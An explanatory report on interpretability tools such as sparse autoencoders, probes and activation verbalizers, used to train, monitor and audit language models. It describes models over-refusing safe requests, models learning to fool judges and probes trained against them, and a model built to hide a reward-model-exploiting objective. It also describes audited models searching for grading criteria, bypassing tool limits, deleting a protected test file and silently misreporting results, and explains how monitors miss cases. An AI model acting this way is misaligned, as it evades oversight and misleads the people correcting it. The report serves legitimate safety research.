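The first reply is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, whose weights don't change during training. The model in training writes an answer, the frozen copy processes it, and the probe scores the copy's activations. Training can then change the text but not the network that produces those activations. Goodfire did this in *Features as Rewards*, and reports that its probes worked equally well on the trained model's own activations after training.

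Fel and colleagues tested the approach on a harder task, training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters to give fewer harmful answers. When a frozen copy supplied the reward, the average harmfulness score on a set of dangerous requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, while the original probe's AUC fell only from 0.87 to about 0.85. When training could adjust the activations directly, AUC fell to 0.64 in one model and 0.52 in the other, and harmful answers were more common. However, the models trained with the frozen copy refused 14 to 20% of safe requests, compared with 2 to 10% for those trained with direct adjustment. With much longer training, the frozen-copy models began to produce repeated refusals and long moralising passages, which scored well because they weren't harmful.

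A frozen copy also loses part of a probe's appeal because, like Rakuten's sidecar, it can't show what the model in training is computing. In the Countdown test, the frozen reader was a different, larger model, Qwen3.6 35B. It did as well as any other version there and best on chess. This makes it more like an LLM judge that takes little compute than a way to see the trained model's own workings. Wong and colleagues chose to read the model in training because they consider that more realistic for large training runs.

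### Refitting the probe or holding signals back

If the signal has moved, a developer can train a new probe to find it. This worked well in Goodfire's experiments. New linear probes reached 97 to 98% accuracy at every stage of Countdown training. In the harmfulness test, the original probe's AUC was 0.30, worse than guessing, after 400 updates of the riskier method, while new probes reached 0.83 to 0.87. After the sycophancy training, the original probe's score fell from 0.98 to 0.93, while a new probe scored perfectly.

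These checks used labelled texts that already existed, such as answers from the model before training. Reusing texts means refitting takes little work, but the checks only show that the trained model still distinguishes familiar examples. If training produces a new kind of misbehaviour, someone has to find and label examples before a new probe can learn to detect it. A linear probe also isn't always enough. In the bird experiments, after some training, no linear probe could detect the background, although a more complex classifier still could.

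A more cautious policy is to train against one signal and keep others out of training as an independent check. The evidence that this works is mixed. When Wong and colleagues trained a model against one LLM judge, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three judges not used in training fell by 30 to 34%, so much of what the model had learned about deceiving one judge worked on the others. Probes can share a weakness too. In the harmfulness test, the direct penalty acted on layer 19, but existing probes became less accurate from about layer 6 onwards.

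Signals seem to last longer when training doesn't use them. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Qu, 2026) describes a monitor of internal activity that was prepared on an early version of a coding model. It still detected reward hacking in a later version, after reinforcement learning had made the behaviour more common. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) found that coding models began to recognise gaps in their grader before they exploited them often. Questioning the model gave the best forecasts of this exploitation, though probes could read related information from its activations. A developer could use such a warning to pause training and repair the grader, without adding the signal to the loss.

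In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) avoid the penalty in another way. They let the model learn from flagged answers but confine that learning to a separate set of parameters, which they delete after training. In small models, this also removed cheating that the monitor couldn't detect. The monitor can be as simple as a keyword search, so the method may compete with feature-level tools more than it relies on them.

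### SAEs, probes and released models

Most of this work is feature-level only in the loose sense. The table lists the tool each method uses and the largest language model in the experiments above.

| Training method | Source of the concept | Largest language model |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a direction | SAE latent or difference of averages | None (tested on images) |
| Adding a direction | Difference of averages | 7 billion parameters |
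| Penalty on reliance, X-rays | SAE latents, rated by Claude | None (tested on images) |
| Penalty on reliance, sycophancy | Difference of averages | 32 billion |
| Reward for fewer hallucinations | Probes | 12 billion |
| Reward penalty for cheating | Probe or difference of averages | 9 billion |

Goodfire's strongest results with SAEs therefore come from images, while its best language model results don't need an SAE. SAEs do allow instructions that would take a lot of work to specify with labelled examples. In one demonstration, Fel and colleagues used latents to make a dog classifier rely on the tongue when it was visible and on the ears when it wasn't. It is unclear whether anyone building a chatbot needs such rules.

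All of these experiments are at the first degree of adoption. Neither *Features as Rewards* nor the November paper names a released model that a developer trained this way, and Wong and colleagues say only that they hope for use in production. Users couldn't tell whether a released model had been trained this way, so the developer would have to confirm it.

According to Booth, Goodfire has tested its November method only on models about one three-hundredth the size of the largest systems. Fel expects larger models to represent concepts more cleanly, which would make the method easier to apply, but his paper describes the effect on monitorability at that scale as an open question. Naomi Saphra of Boston University told Booth that the work could be a breakthrough, but that its practical use would depend partly on whether the gains justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the right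 patterns. She had commented on the manuscript before publication, so her view isn't fully independent.

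## What do features add to safety checks before release?

Safety staff who check a model before release often don't know which problems to look for, so they have no labelled examples to train a probe on. But mistakes matter far less in a pre-release check than in a live monitor. If a tool gives an auditor ten leads and eight are false, the auditor has lost some time but still found two problems.

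### Looking for concepts nobody has specified

Peng and colleagues base their case for SAEs on work of this kind. They call a concept unknown if a researcher can't say in advance that it is the answer, even if the concept is familiar. In one of their examples, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, kept the latents that best predicted readers' engagement, and had a language model label them. Surprise is a familiar concept, but a researcher might not have guessed that it predicts clicks. Another team applied SAEs to people's ratings of chatbot answers and found that raters often preferred toxic ones, which matters because developers train models on such ratings.

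A dictionary suits this work because it contains many precise concepts but is short enough to search. An unreliable latent also does less harm here than in a monitor. If a latent for surprise fires on only 60% of surprising headlines, a monitor built on it misses the other 40%. But a researcher who takes only the idea from the latent can count surprising headlines some other way, so the latent's misses don't affect the count.

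Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the most important tasks may involve known concepts and that their distinction may be too neat. A more practical difficulty is that an SAE can only help an auditor find a missing concept if it has learned that concept, and the auditor cannot know in advance whether it has.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic tested SAEs on a model that it had deliberately given a hidden flaw. In an exercise published in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. They made up 52 biases that reward models supposedly share, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate and scoring answers lower if they advise seeing a doctor. They first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of these biases, then trained it to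 act on 47 of them while hiding that it was doing so.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model as a customer would, did not. This is good evidence that access matters. Between them, the successful teams used SAEs, tried to trick the model and searched the training data, so the exercise can't show how much the SAEs added.

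Later work suggests that features added little beyond a search of the training data. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a study led by Trenton Bricken in which AI agents repeated the audit. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the invented documents but failed with one trained on data without them, so the SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way to search its training data.

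In their own version of the audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents an SAE trained only on general text. With it, the agents found latents for single biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that the model was exploiting reward models. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once. Agents with the data from every stage did worse because they expected the fault to come from the later stages and mostly searched there. The SAE didn't reliably improve the success rate with any combination of tools, though it might have pointed these agents to the right stage.

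### Persona latents at OpenAI

A 2025 study at OpenAI supports the argument for discovery much better. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. To find out why, Miles Wang and colleagues ran an SAE on the model's activations before and after fine-tuning and picked out the latents whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with these latents to see which changed its behaviour.

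The latent with the strongest effect represented a "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model misbehave, and turning it down made the fine-tuned model behave better. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

Nobody had to guess beforehand that a persona was involved, and steering tested the idea without relying on the latent's label. However, the researchers deliberately made these models misbehave, so this was a published experiment rather than a check on a model awaiting release. Now that the concept is known, a developer could also look for it with a simpler direction, such as one of Anthropic's persona vectors.

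### Signs of a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic has used SAEs to check models before release and has reported the results in its system cards, which describe each new model's abilities and risks. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers what the company believes was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. Staff trained an SAE on the model's middle layer during post-training, the phase that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They ran the SAE on an early version of the model and the final one, then ranked the latents by how much their average activation had grown between the two on various sets of prompts.

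The latents that had grown most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into wrongdoing included "fake or suspicious content", "machine-generated text" and "rationalism and AI safety". This suggests that the model had come to represent such scenarios as artificial. But the pattern was not obvious, because many of the other top latents concerned things like colons in data files or fragments of words. Staff had also written the labels of the interesting ones by hand.

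The model had also become more likely to say that it suspected a test, so staff had a reason to investigate even without the SAE. They needed the model's internals to find out whether it behaved well partly because it recognised the test. They steered against 14 directions associated with tests or fiction, one at a time, and reran the scenarios. Ten of the directions were SAE latents and four were differences between pairs of prompts.

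| Scenarios | Answers that mention a test, no steering | Misaligned actions, no steering | Misaligned actions, most harmful direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptations to misbehave (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Sabotage of research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Steering against ten random latents produced no misaligned actions on the first set of prompts, so the increase wasn't just a side effect of steering. In one simulated audit, suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" latent led the model to train a system on user data marked "Do Not Use", even though it wrote that this broke the rules.

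Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* pointed out that the results don't suggest the model was secretly misaligned. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the first set and over 40% of the second without steering, so recognising tests explains only part of the newer model's improvement. The latents also only weakly predicted which unsteered answers would be misaligned.

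Anthropic could have done much of this without an SAE. One of the most striking transcripts, in which the model deleted incriminating files, came from a pair of prompts that contrasted an AI being tested with an AI having a conversation. The SAE's distinctive contribution was to show, without anyone specifying the concept, that representations of fakeness had grown during training.

### Checking Claude Mythos Preview during training

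With Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, Anthropic went from comparing two versions to sampling transcripts throughout post-training. Staff listed concepts, including deception, reward hacking and distress, and used contrasting pairs of examples to find latents for each. They recorded the highest value each latent reached in a transcript and flagged transcripts in the top 1% relative to a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and discarded groups with an innocent explanation, such as the model reading about deception. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

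The sorting step matters because false flags from many latents add up. Suppose the check used 50 unrelated latents, each with a 1% chance of flagging an ordinary transcript. About 40% of ordinary transcripts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) would then get at least one flag.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" latent was active while the model searched its file system for the grading criteria. In another, a "security bypass" latent was active while the model found a way to run commands that its tools didn't offer. In a third, a bug in the training set-up had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, while a latent for guilt over moral wrongdoing was active. Anthropic worried that rewarding this behavior could teach the model to ignore restrictions. It fixed some of the training problems the check revealed but never trained directly against the latents, which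 avoids the risk to monitorability described in the previous section.

This use differs somewhat from the one Peng and colleagues have in mind. Most of the concepts were on the list from the start, and the contrasting examples could have produced a direction for each without an SAE. But staff didn't know which transcripts to read. Anthropic reports no comparison with simpler directions or with an LLM judge reading the same transcripts, so it's unclear how much the SAE improved the search.

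An active latent is also weak evidence of intent. When the model was searching for login credentials, strengthening a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made it stop and refuse. Anthropic thinks the latent represents both the risky action and a negative reaction to it.

### Later models and release decisions

The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 treats the Mythos Preview check as an established procedure. Anthropic reports that interpretability work on Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, found signs that the model recognised some reckless actions as transgressive while carrying them out. It also reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish tests from real use, though this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far. Audits of model internals are now a regular part of Anthropic's releases, and they count as internal use.

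No release decision is publicly known to have depended on what a latent showed. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 despite the findings about tests and called it very likely one of the most trustworthy systems yet. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public, but Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* attributes this to the model's ability to find exploitable flaws in almost any software. The audits have had more influence on training and on Anthropic's view that its tests need to be more realistic. Outsiders can't easily check any of these findings, because running an SAE on a Claude model requires access to its activations.

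### Turning activations into text

Anthropic increasingly uses another tool, the natural language autoencoder, to read activations. Like an SAE, it learns without labels by reconstructing activations, but it encodes each activation as ordinary text rather than as a sparse list of latents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build the tool from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one token in its prompt and writes a few short passages about it. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the earlier layers and turns the text back into an activation. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, as in an SAE but without the sparsity penalty.

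The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbalizer is trained by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when its text leads to a closer reconstruction. After training, the reconstructions captured 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. Subhash Kantamneni, who led the unfavourable tests of SAE probes, is one of the paper's lead authors.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the team first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from its starting point. Paraphrasing the text or translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which is good evidence that the text's ordinary meaning carries most of the information.

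The tool helped in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the answer was in Russian, the verbalizer's text mentioned Russian well before the answer began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. This led staff to suspect, and then find, faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. It is hard to think of a labelled dataset that would have led them there, so this is a better example of discovery than most of the SAE results.

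### Measuring awareness of tests

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the tool to look for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it. They sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the tool's text for any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. The share of transcripts counted exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 test sets, including seven where the model never mentioned a test. Making the prompts more realistic generally lowered this share.

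For comparison, the rate was 4% (2 of 50 transcripts) in Anthropic's own coding sessions. The team treats this as the approximate noise level. But with so few transcripts, the true rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%, so the team can conclude little from a test set that scores just above 5%.

The gap was clearer in Mythos Preview. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in 7.6% of the model's turns in simulated audits, compared with about 0.3% of turns in internal coding sessions. Most of the awareness in the audits was unspoken. A simpler probe, built from contrasting prompts, was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. When the two methods disagree, no independent record of what the model represented exists to show which is right.

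### The hidden objective again, and invented details

The repeat of the hidden-objective audit gives the most direct comparison between natural language autoencoders and SAEs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained both tools on general text at the same layer and gave them to agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data succeeded about 12% of the time with a natural language autoencoder and under 3% of the time with other tools. This is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed in most attempts.

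The conditions were also favourable. The team chose a layer where earlier research had found a latent for reward-model bias, and the concept never appeared in the output of autoencoders trained at a later layer. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model with the hidden objective, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reasonably reply that they would also start from a copy of the model when auditing a production system.

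A bigger problem is that the verbalizer produces false claims. Given a passage about Korean historical records, its output named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the output for general themes, which were more reliable than details, and for claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens, which were more likely to be true. They measured errors by comparing claims about the input with the original passage, but this method can't check claims about the model's unspoken reasoning. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain.

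### Are they replacing SAEs?

Anthropic has already shifted from SAE features to other tools for some safety checks. It used SAE features to look for test awareness in Sonnet 4.5, but relied mainly on a verbalizer and contrasting prompts for Mythos Preview. The verbalizer can also pick up concepts that the SAE lacks. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. About 10% of the verbalizer's passages referred to grading, but Anthropic found no active SAE feature for it. The company trusted the verbalizer and suggested that the SAE might be too small to have learned the concept.

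This gap makes an inactive latent hard to interpret. In another transcript, the model had instructions not to look at certain database records, but an overly broad search returned the answer to its task. No worrying latent was active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic took as a sign that the leak was accidental. That may well be right, but it is also possible that no latent existed for the relevant concept.

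SAEs are still better suited than verbalizers to scanning large numbers of transcripts. A verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so running it on every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. SAEs also provide a separate check on the verbalizer's output. When a rigged tool gave Opus 4.6 492 as the answer to a sum that equals 491, the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The verbalizer's text suggested that the model had already worked out the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then traced the effects of SAE latents and found one for numbers ending in 91 that was active before the tool replied and outweighed the tool's result.

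Auditors may soon have more tools to compare, including a method introduced in a July 2026 paper on a "global workspace" in language models.

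## How far can a feature and its label be trusted?

If a latent stays inactive, the concept in its label may be absent, or the latent may have missed it. An auditor with a few transcripts can check by reading them, but nobody reads all the traffic that a live monitor leaves unflagged. Researchers have traced such misses to several defects in SAEs, some of which matter much more than others in production.

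### Reconstruction error

A monitor that uses only the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) misses any part of the model's activations that the SAE fails to reconstruct. In Anthropic's SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, that part accounted for up to about a third of the variance in the activations.

A low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that the latents are right either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simplified SAE that has no sparsity penalty or offsets and uses the same weights for its encoder and decoder. In one example, a model has three features with strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 but only two numbers to store them in. The first number stores the first feature, and the second stores the second feature minus the third, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2).

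An optimal SAE of this kind gives the three latents the values 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These values reconstruct the activation with zero error, but the strongest feature looks weak and the second strongest doesn't appear at all.

Cui and colleagues show that this kind of SAE recovers every feature correctly if the features are so rare that two almost never occur together. Real text probably doesn't meet that condition, since a single prompt can be part of a story in French about chemistry. If larger SAEs behave the same way, a latent for dangerous chemistry may be least reliable when an attacker surrounds the request with other material.

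### Absorption

Absorption happens when a general latent fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover because a more specific latent represents them instead. The sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose a model represents medical advice and dosage as orthogonal unit vectors, and a question about dosage activates both with strength 1. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct the activation. If the penalty is 0.1 per unit of latent activation, the total penalty is 0.2.

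The SAE can reduce the penalty to 0.14 by pointing the dosage latent halfway between the two directions, because that latent can then rebuild the activation alone, with a value of about 1.41. The "medical advice" latent then stays at zero even though the question asks for medical advice. Its label may still look right, because people write labels from the examples that activate a latent, and this latent fires on other medical questions.

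Suppose users send 1,000 requests for medical advice, and the dosage latent has absorbed 200 of them. A monitor built on the "medical advice" latent alone can catch at most 800. Lowering its threshold won't recover the others, because the latent's value on them is zero. The monitor would miss the whole subject of dosage, which could be the part its operator cares about most. A classifier that uses the full dictionary is less exposed because it can also give weight to the dosage latent, provided its training examples include questions about dosage.

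*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured absorption in SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. Average absorption was about 5% in one SAE trained on 500 million tokens and 2 to 4% in versions trained on 5 to 50 million, so more data didn't reduce it. The SAE trained on 500 million tokens is a fairly easy case, though. Nearly 1,300 of its latents were active per token, compared with fewer than 300 in the Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs, and a stricter limit on active latents favors absorption during training. Even when average absorption is low, a single latent can miss most cases of its concept.

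### Missed paraphrases

Absorption is one cause of low sensitivity, where a latent often fails to fire on text very similar to the examples that activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured this in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each latent, they collected 15 snippets that activated it and had GPT-4.1-mini write ten similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of these new snippets that activate it. GPT-4.1-mini saw the examples but not the latent's label, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

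A low score might still mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. To check, the team mixed 62 new snippets that had failed to activate their latents with real examples and unrelated text, and had people rate them all without knowing which was which. The raters found 79% of the failed snippets indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real examples. This is good evidence that the low scores were due to the latents rather than to GPT-4.1-mini.

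Tian and colleagues tested 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores from an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, which has about a million latents. Most did well, but 82 fired on at most half of the new snippets, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. A latent can therefore have a good interpretability score but poor sensitivity, and the two measures were only weakly correlated (0.24).

Larger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, at 0.85 to 0.87 in SAEs with a million latents compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000. This makes monitoring harder, because a large dictionary is more likely to contain a precise latent for a narrow danger, but that latent is less likely to catch every mention of it. At a sensitivity of 0.86, a monitor built on one latent would miss about one paraphrase in seven.

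Real monitors could easily do worse. The test counted any activation above zero as a success, while a monitor usually needs a higher threshold to avoid false alarms. The team also excluded up to 79% of the latents in the largest SAEs because they fired too rarely or didn't fire reliably on shortened versions of their own examples. Latents for rare and dangerous subjects could well be among those excluded. To learn how a particular latent performs, an operator would have to write its own paraphrases in every language its customers use.

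### Different dictionaries for the same model

Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same model and the same data, but from different random starting weights, or seeds. The SAEs learned substantially different features.

Gleb Gerasimov and colleagues offered a more reassuring interpretation in 2026. They found that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to the reconstruction and lie in small groups of directions that do recur. Different SAEs may be using different axes for the same space, just as someone can describe a position on a flat map with north and east axes or with two diagonal ones.

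Ghosh and colleagues kept the set-up fixed and varied the amount of training data. They paired each latent in an SAE trained on less data with a latent in a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, once by comparing encoder weights and once by comparing dictionary directions. In the strict test, a latent counted as recovered only if both pairings chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

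| SAE design | Training tokens | Both pairings agree | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK, a variant of TopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

Even the best of these SAEs recovered fewer than half of the reference latents. A looser match is weak evidence that two latents are similar, because some loosely matched pairs had completely different labels. In one pair, the first latent's label described medical topics, particularly cancer, while the second's described mathematical expressions and code.

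The SAEs trained on less data still reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, and classifiers built on a single latent were about as accurate. So if a company retrained its SAE and then its classifier, the new monitor would probably catch much the same messages. The explanations are less stable, because the latent that a company tells a customer caused a message to be blocked might not exist in a second SAE. After retraining, the company would also have to redo any labels and thresholds tied to individual latents.

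More data may not fix this. Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data end up with the same dictionary if several conditions hold. One condition is that the training objective has only one best dictionary, which is not guaranteed.

### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

A latent in an SAE can be reliable even when its label is misleading. Labelling pipelines often give the most weight to the text that activates a latent most strongly, but a monitor also has to handle weaker activations. If the monitor's operator lowers the threshold to catch more cases, more of the flags come from text that had little influence on the label.

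It is hard to say how often this happens, but Tian and colleagues came across the problem indirectly. In early trials, they gave GPT-4.1-mini the automated label along with the examples, and the new snippets it wrote activated the latent less often than when it saw only the examples. They attributed this to labels that were too general or imprecise.

Liu and Deng (2026) object more basically, in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, that the text that activates a latent shows when it fires but not what changes in the model as a result. That effect matters a great deal for steering, though hardly at all for a monitor that looks for phone numbers. Anthropic, for example, found that steering with a latent labelled as awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias.

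### Random baselines

SAEs trained on transformers with random weights can get average label and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on trained transformers. Such scores therefore often can't establish whether an SAE has captured the complex features that a model learns in training, although some latents in trained models clearly did reflect learned computation. The scores may be similar because text already consists of many sparse, overlapping features, which a random network largely preserves.

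An auditor who treats a latent for deception as evidence about the model's reasoning could be seriously misled, because a latent that merely tracks talk of deception could have just as good a label. Comparisons with random latents or random directions, like the one in Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, help with this problem. The problem is minor for a monitor that detects personal data, since the data is in the text whatever the model does with it.

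### Repairs to the dictionary

Bart Bussmann and colleagues proposed nested dictionaries, usually called Matryoshka SAEs, in 2025. Each dictionary contains a series of smaller ones, and each of these has to reconstruct the activation using only its own latents. In the version that Ghosh and colleagues tested, the smallest part of a 16,384-latent dictionary has 512 latents. If "medical advice" is in that part and "dosage" isn't, the small dictionary has to reconstruct activations from dosage questions without the "dosage" latent, so training favors keeping the general latent active on them. Bussmann and colleagues reported that this reduced absorption. The wider problem of low sensitivity remains, and Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity falls in Matryoshka SAEs too as they get larger.

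Cui and colleagues suggest changing the reconstruction loss instead, to give less weight to errors in the activation entries that mix the most features. They report that this made latents more interpretable and more specific to single concepts. But they derive the weights from the same simplified theory, and they don't claim that this weighting makes the latents reproducible.

Block-sparse dictionaries represent a concept with a small group of directions that activate together, rather than assuming that each concept is a single direction. A rabbit can then occupy several dimensions, with its ears in one place and its face in another. The Cognitive Revolution reports that Goodfire has recovered meaningful groups in image models without labels, and that the method avoids some of the problems of SAEs. It could plausibly improve reproducibility if unstable latents are different axes for the same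 space. But these claims come from the vendor without measurements, and a demonstration on images is weak evidence about monitoring text.

### Reading a latent from its weights

Liu and Deng try to improve the description of what each latent does without changing the dictionary. They compare a latent's dictionary direction with the weights of the model's final output step to find which tokens the latent makes more likely. They also compare its encoder weights with the model's token embeddings to find which tokens activate it. Neither comparison requires text or a second language model.

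A latent passes Liu and Deng's test if its top tokens have similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On average, about 24% of latents passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in Gemma 2 9B. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng chose after inspecting examples, and latents that fail aren't necessarily meaningless. A latent can also affect which earlier words the model attends to, without favouring any particular token.

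To check the method, the researchers switched off latents that had passed the test and measured the change in the model's score for the token each one should promote. In 88 to 100% of pairs, the change was larger for the latent that had passed than for a matched latent that had failed, and it was usually many times larger. This is solid evidence that the weights predict a real effect. However, the check used only the prompt that activated each latent most strongly, so it doesn't show how well the prediction holds for weak activations.

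The method, like the test by Arad and colleagues, makes it easier to choose latents for steering. It doesn't make a latent fire on paraphrases it would otherwise miss.

### Are the neurons already readable?

Reconstruction error, absorption and seed dependence all arise from training a second network to describe the model, which would be unnecessary if the model's own neurons were readable. On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are readable, and that researchers had misread the main evidence for superposition. That evidence came from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper he co-wrote.

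The most famous example was a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* gives further evidence: the noses of bullet trains and the corners of pool tables also activate the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. In a revision on 30 October, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars.

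Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects as training continues. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy" at all. He also retrained InceptionV1 with modern architectural improvements, keeping the data and model size the same. Nearly all the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, whereas almost none had been before.

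Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's output, so a neuron that means one thing when positive and another when negative can count as two clean poles. The audit was preliminary, and he warns that the figure depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single thing.

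In 2023 his team at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the reported jump from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison. The 1.7% and 70% figures are at least for the same model, but the tools and the standard for a clear meaning have changed. Sampling error on 500 is only about four percentage points either way, so the choice of standard matters far more.

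### Tests and criticism of the claim

Goodfire followed the essay with a more technical paper on another Qwen model, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model was 95% accurate at distinguishing passages that activated a neuron from random text. The descriptions also let the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

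These tests are much better than judging whether an explanation sounds right, because a clever enough reader can find something in common among almost any list of things. The newsletter Hyperdimensional illustrates Cammarata's idea with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. Only new examples can show whether such a theme is real or a coincidence. But telling examples apart from random text is easier than telling dangerous requests apart from similar harmless ones, which a monitor has to do. The neuron descriptions, like labels for latents, work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really are polysemantic.

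Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of his examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He also doubts that readable neurons would give a complete picture, because a neuron with an innocent meaning could combine with others to form part of a harmful plan. Better labels are less likely to resolve this second objection. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports two further criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside leading models.

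In January, *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) had started from the opposite assumption, that neurons with several distinct meanings are widespread, and proposed a system of AI agents to explain them. Part of the disagreement is about whether a group of loosely related meanings counts as one function or several. Developers can use a neuron in a monitor without settling this, as long as they know which inputs make it fire.

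Some of the support comes from outside Goodfire. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE latents do. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that was active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and the author of a Gospel (John the Evangelist). In both cases, the neuron added the name "John" to the output. Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

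### Uses that might not need an SAE

Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They report that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in fine-tuned models.

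If these results hold up, a developer without labelled data could look for a suitable neuron before training an SAE. Neurons have no reconstruction error, and everyone who studies the same model sees the same ones. A developer with good labels would probably still do better with a linear probe. Anyone relying on a single neuron would also have to check it on paraphrases, since a neuron, like a latent, can miss cases.

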